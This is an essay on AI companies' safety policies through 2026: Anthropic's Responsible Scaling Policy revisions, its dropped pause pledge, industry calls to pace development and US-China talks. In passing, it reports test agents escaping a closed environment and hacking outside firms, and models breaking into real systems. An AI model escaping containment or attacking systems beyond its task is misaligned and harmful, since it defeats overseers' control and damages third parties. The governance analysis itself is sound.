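Six weeks before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, based on an idea that METR was developing. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model developed a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

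| Level | Models it covered | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, as in Claude 2 | Basic security, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy themselves | Security against theft by criminals and terrorists, tests in which experts fail to obtain dangerous help |
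| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined later |

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. It planned to test a model each time the model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

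Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered the warning before the next level's security was ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### What Anthropic expected from others

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would lead its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies in a race to the top, and that governments might eventually turn these into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It already suspected that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the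 time they were needed.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such documents, but let them write their own rules and did not tell them when to stop.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted to build agreement about the risks, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and push companies to work urgently on safeguards. METR's first article on the subject had recommended an escape clause in case cautious developers slowed down and careless ones did not. A developer using the clause was supposed to admit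 openly that its work was no longer safe.

### The widening escape clause

Anthropic's first escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

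In a footnote to the same version, Anthropic rejected the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI later used. Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against sources such as search engines and textbooks, but not against other companies' language models. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one.

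Version 2.0, in October 2024, introduced a new clause, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to make a serious case to the American government for regulation if this happened. Ordinary competition could trigger this clause, whereas the earlier one had required something close to a world emergency. A developer with weak safeguards, as DeepSeek had in 2025, could trigger it just by getting close to one of the thresholds.

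OpenAI added its competitor clause six months later. It may have been following Anthropic, or both companies may have been following METR's advice.

The main text of the policy gave a firmer impression. Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards or an equally good temporary measure in place, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training any model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, while the escape clause was in a footnote.

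Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. After reviewing the first year, it reported on its policy updates page that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate reliably. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests by the time it had ASL-3 models. The lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. Its reasons for the changes were mostly technical, but the changes show that the company could revise a promise as its deadline approached.

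### The third safety level, May 2025

The policy's best result came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had not established that any model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer make a good case that this risk was low. Its rules required it to treat a model it could not clear as if the model had crossed the threshold.

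The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such good protection against jailbreaks without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Other departments then had to build them into products, respond to customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure partners selling access to Claude used them too. A published goal made it easier to get this help from people who had other work to do.

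Karnofsky calls this a partial success. He isn't sure that protecting against a few kinds of misuse deserved so much effort, and he thinks the emphasis on preventing theft of model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work. In the same month, Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. The standard previously didn't require it to guard against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that a widely shared jailbreak was a more likely route to a biological attack than theft by an employee, though the change came at a convenient time for the company.

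Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Some competitors soon adopted similar classifiers. The threat of a pause helped produce the safeguards, and Anthropic had them ready when it needed them, so it never had to pause.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

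| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict the model and further training | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | ASL-4, to be defined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
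| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger ones |

A Risk Report has to assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why their benefits justify that danger. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. The Roadmap sets goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic could still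 train a model if it missed a goal, although missing one would embarrass the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued five weeks later, lists two situations in which the company would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, and it would wait until its own protection was at least as good.

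The first rule closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take full precautions only if its lead is large enough. Neither rule applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, the case people worried about in 2023. The second rule also stops applying if even one competitor is careless.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. If several companies had adopted the old rule, each would have had to keep its safeguards as strong as the others'. Under the new rule, they could all keep weak safeguards while waiting for someone else to move first.

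### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that the evidence of danger had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not show that the risk was low, but these results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

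This explains why a pause might not have persuaded anyone else. Karnofsky expected that most people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, while other developers would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. The same point is a weaker reason for the company to abandon its own rule, because the old policy already required Anthropic to take the precaution when it was uncertain, an approach that had worked in May 2025.

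Anthropic's second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. Anthropic was clearly right about the federal level, but the hostility was hardly new in February 2026, and Karnofsky says recent political news did not prompt the change. Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter went further and argued that AI companies help create the political climate, so Anthropic should have been telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Another asked what Anthropic was doing to ensure safety was not left to the companies. A defender of the new policy answered that publishing risks, describing the safeguards the industry needs and inviting outside reviewers would all help promote independent auditing and legislation.

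Anthropic's third reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which calls the highest of its security levels, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. However, Anthropic's old policy had required a minimum of roughly SL4, one level lower, for its most advanced models. In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy, the company had also described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

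Karnofsky gives a better version of this argument. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to defend against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that the effect was similar. The safeguards were possible in principle, but not at the speed Anthropic wanted to maintain, and how much it could slow down depended on its competitors.

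### Was competition the cause?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the removal in an interview with *Time* quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, saying that with AI advancing so rapidly, the company did not feel it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

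Anthropic and fifteen other companies had made a pause commitment together at Seoul in 2024, and version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Kaplan's word "unilateral" was still largely right in practice, because most of the other companies had written only that they might consider pausing.

Karnofsky disagrees with the simplest reading of Kaplan's remark and says the change was mainly about correcting design flaws. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its own rules would have required a pause or slowdown that could greatly harm the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not capable enough to cross a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he worried that the policy was making honest risk assessment harder.

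The company's public record offers some support for this. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold for an extra safety report. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the change saved it little work, but a company in that position has a reason to favour the lower estimate of its model's abilities.

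But the flaw Karnofsky describes comes largely from competition. A pause would be much less damaging if other developers paused too, and he says slowing down might then be a good idea. His account therefore supports Kaplan's explanation more than he suggests.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, which implies that developers would all gain from restraint if they could agree on it. Karnofsky does not think the race fits that description, because he believes some companies not far behind the frontier would take advantage of another developer's pause, whatever they were offered. If he is right, a promise to be careful whenever others are would achieve little, and only rules that bind the unwilling companies would help.

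Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It removed the pledge because of the harm it expected from competition, before the pledge had forced it to pause.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics were angriest about how Anthropic had presented the old policy. One LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. Another called the change a breach of a meaningful promise that people had relied on when choosing careers. A critic also argued that a commitment is not really a commitment if whoever made it can rewrite it at any time.

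Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would pause alone, and wishes it had not. But he argues that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, that revising it took him a year of hard work, and that people should judge the new rules on their merits. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of decisions people had based on those promises.

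The escape clause is a partial defence for Anthropic, because anyone who read the footnotes after October 2024 could see that the pledge depended on competitors. But most people reasonably relied on the opening sentence, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

Some critics suspected a simpler, financial motive. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become very rich when the company sold shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell this motive apart from the fear of falling behind, because a pause would threaten both Anthropic's revenue and its position in the race.

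Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. He still thought it was more honest to break them openly now than to do so silently later or change the rules just before a release.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to share its chief executive's "shirking-of-responsibility stance on government regulations".

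### The verdict from GovAI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote a balanced assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They first reacted rather negatively, because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that the company would attract much less attention by publishing a report that acknowledged an unacceptable risk but justified the release.

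Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and add other measures. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

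They especially valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when it could do so at a similar cost, which could encourage a race to the top. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. They thought Anthropic could easily have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

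Their judgement that openness is better than an empty promise seems right, but it applies only if the pledge was empty, and the ASL-3 case suggests it was not entirely empty. Karnofsky himself says the old commitments made people work harder, and he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will have as much force.

### Revisions after version 3.0, and the response of competitors

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, in versions 3.1 to 3.4. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause when no rule required it to, and reported that it had met two Roadmap goals. One of these goals required it only to start ambitious security research projects, not to complete them. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which improved oversight.

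The July changes, listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), were more mixed. Anthropic now had to disclose when it removed material from a public Risk Report. But it could show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

The July definition also made the threshold for a "highly capable" model harder to reach. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the earlier rate, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. The model could then cross the April threshold but not the July one, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest. But the compulsory outside reviews and both promised delays depend on this threshold,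 so they may now come later.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. OpenAI did not clearly do so in the months that followed. Its competitor clause was older than version 3.0, and it tightened its safeguards for Astra in the summer of 2026. But new laws and a serious accident may have offset any temptation to follow Anthropic, so OpenAI's conduct does not show that the fear was groundless.

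### Did the promise hold?

Anthropic's pledge strongly supports assumption 2. A developer that cared more about safety than most made a demanding promise, widened the exceptions, and withdrew the promise when it expected to have to keep it. Its senior staff named competitors as a reason, and its new rules depend on what competitors do, which is unusually good evidence that race pressure helped cause the change.

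But the assumption, as officials' fears first suggested it, is too broad. Anthropic kept its promise to introduce ASL-3 safeguards, which took a great deal of work but did not require it to fall behind. Version 3.0 kept those safeguards without making them conditional on what anyone else did. Anthropic also delayed training a new model in late 2026, when it no longer had a general pledge to do so. A promise made alone can evidently last while the burden of keeping it is moderate. The promise Anthropic gave up could have obliged it to stop for years while its competitors continued.

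## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause on its own, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a public statement asking for a slowdown that would apply to all of them. Several company leaders backed the idea in September. The American and Chinese presidents also agreed to talk about the risks. But by December, no two competitors had accepted a common limit on the pace of development.

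Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a collective action problem. If a law slows every company at once, each gains the extra safety without falling behind. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want such a law and still keep pace with competitors until it passes, but one who only wanted good publicity would behave in much the same way.

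### The statement of July 2026

The statement followed a series of security failures. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked outside companies. The incident later affected how OpenAI handled Astra. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Sam Altman, who usually advocates fast progress, called the OpenAI incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios, he said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

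On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request was that the American government help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). A copy of the list from the first day has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

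The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They signed as individuals, without committing their employers to anything, and left it to others to decide when a slowdown would be necessary. This probably helped the statement attract so many people, since even someone who expects that a slowdown will never be necessary can support having the option. It also limits what we can infer from the number of signatures.

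Some supporters wanted more, including Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who endorsed the statement a week later, when it had more than 1,300 signatures. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he said the recent break-ins showed the need for clear and mandatory rules.

### What company leaders promised in September

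Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to start slowing the improvement of their models' capabilities soon. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the OpenAI incident, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

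He explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so he thought studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more powerful systems. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

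Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Each developer | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Developers in democracies, with help from governments | Leading companies have promised to develop standards, without limits on pace |
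| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | The United States and China have a dialogue, without agreed limits |

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was to give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would be able to check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so Anthropic had not promised to delay training any model.

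Other leaders promised no more than that. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

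Letting in evaluators is still useful for a later agreement. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, firms can restrain each other only if they notice quickly when another speeds up. An evaluator who sees a firm's training plans could report a speed-up without revealing the plans to competitors. Amodei similarly called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace. The second step is harder because, as he acknowledged, some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies would probably need the government's permission.

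Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for letting evaluators in but found that the evaluators did not have the full access of an employee, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. If evaluators cannot see a company's most valuable research, they are unlikely to notice when the company speeds up.

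### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House and signed a one-page document with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of controls that each company accepted. Each would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring worked, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

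Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* noted that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise the companies, and no certification system. The companies also did not settle who the auditors would be or exactly what they would test. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions about frontier AI unanswered.

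The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, which makes it weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which five of the same six companies made a pause commitment. It is stronger on supervision because it calls for both internal and external checks. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored zero on involving internal auditors.

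Trump had already rejected Amodei's call to slow down, according to Alberto. At the signing, he again described AI as a contest with China that would probably have no second place. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, as reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He evidently saw no conflict between asking companies to control their models and urging them to win, and the accord lets them try to do both.

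### The dialogue with China

A few days before the accord, Xi Jinping visited Washington. He and Trump established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the Chinese government's statement, which confirmed the same points in almost the same words but used "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence".

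A communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was an accident. But how useful a channel is depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP. Neither government had published these details. In mid-November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) still could not establish whether the channel was working.

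The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super", a marked change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

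Nothing the two presidents have announced requires either government to slow its companies down, test their models or accept inspections. The two countries' rivalry continued during the talks. On 16 November, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump felt freer to approve talks because he was confident that America was ahead. Chan also said that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump's confidence, a comfortable lead made cooperation easier, as Anthropic had expected in its scenarios for 2028.

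### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

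According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

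Amodei compared six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the forecasters asked how much later the world would face a dangerous model. A delay at one company can greatly affect its lead while barely changing when the world faces such a model.

One reason is that Anthropic continues its smaller experiments when a training run stops, and its existing models continue to help with them. Suppose the next model would have made research 6 per cent faster. In 42 days without it, the researchers would make as much progress as they would have made in 39.6 days with it, so they would lose only 2.4 days of progress. The delayed run can also use whatever they discover in the meantime. This example is much simpler than a forecasting model, but it shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days.

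Other companies keep working during a delay at Anthropic, so the delay does not change when a dangerous capability first appears if OpenAI or Google would have reached it first. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Amodei proposed slowing AI development by requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with safety research exempt.

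In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Superintelligence 37 days later |
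| 60-day wait before using new models for research | Superintelligence 126 days later |
| Amodei's goal | An extra year or two before critical capabilities |

A 14-day wait can have a greater effect than a six-week delay because it would recur with each new model. But it does not stop research, since a company can continue its research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not gain the year or two he wanted.

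Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was angrier. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the decisive level of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

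The small estimates are a good reason not to treat Anthropic's delay as a solution, but a weaker reason to oppose the delay itself. Six weeks may be enough to fix a particular security problem, regardless of how the delay affects when superintelligence arrives. The delay also tests whether a company can hold back at all when its competitors do not.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Many critics thought the companies were asking for a slowdown because it suited them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that outsiders could not verify the delay to the training run, because they did not know the original date and would not be able to confirm the new one. Anthropic had also kept releasing products on schedule, including a new pair of models ten days before the share listing.

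The same critic found some evidence in Anthropic's favour. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. A company has legal reasons not to invent such a statement, and Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months, which Amodei said had probably used up much of a several-month lead. It seems unlikely that all of this was for show. But the critic is right that someone must be able to check a promise about dates, and embedded evaluators would be the obvious choice if they had enough access.

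A related objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules for frontier developers would favour established companies with large legal teams. He also said Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reported. In Paris, JD Vance had similarly asked who benefits from safety rules.

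The details of the proposal do not fit this suspicion very well. A waiting period holds back whichever company has the newest model, so it should help competitors catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. An incumbent looking for protection would more likely ask for a single federal law and a limit on lawsuits. Audits and risk assessments might still be a heavy burden for a new company trying to reach the frontier, though training a frontier model already costs far more.

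Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can extend a waiting period can also use that power to favour some companies and punish others. Critics were already worried in October that political appointees would alter the findings of the American testing centre. Amodei's proposal relies on a competent and fairly independent agency, which the United States does not yet have for AI.

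Mowshowitz raised a different doubt about sincerity. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, the disagreement is about whether such an agreement is possible. Otherwise, fear of rivals is only part of his reason for continuing, and the benefits he expects from AI explain much of the rest.

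### Would a slowdown cost America its lead?

The most common objection is that China would continue developing AI. In his first essay, Amodei set the condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore combined pacing with export controls and measures against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

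Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, with few exceptions. If China kept up its present speed, a slowdown long enough to gain that time would use up the entire lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI development would slow down too, because much of its speed comes from following American companies. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. If the leader slows down, the cyclist behind has less shelter and must work harder to pass.

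ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies put into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires multiplying compute, not just adding to it.

The Institute for Progress estimates that having 16 times as much compute gives American developers a 13-month lead over China, and that distillation reduces this lead by about six and a half months. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about three and a quarter months. American developers who gave up half their compute would still be about three months ahead, and would fall level only after giving up three-quarters of their compute. This assumes that distillation always saves China the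 same amount of time, but Chinese developers would have less to copy as the gap closed, so the last part of the lead might shrink more slowly.

In the other scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. If they wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers also wait six months longer for the models they learn from, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, it might even grow. To the public, Chinese developers would appear to have caught up, since the strongest American models would still be unreleased. American companies would also lose revenue, according to ChinaTalk, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

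This second scenario is easier to reconcile with competition, but as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it isn't pacing. Capabilities would still grow as fast inside the companies, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Holding models back would help most against misuse by the public and least against the danger Amodei put first. It would also stop only some kinds of copying, because spies can steal weights or methods before a release and researchers can share ideas in conversation.

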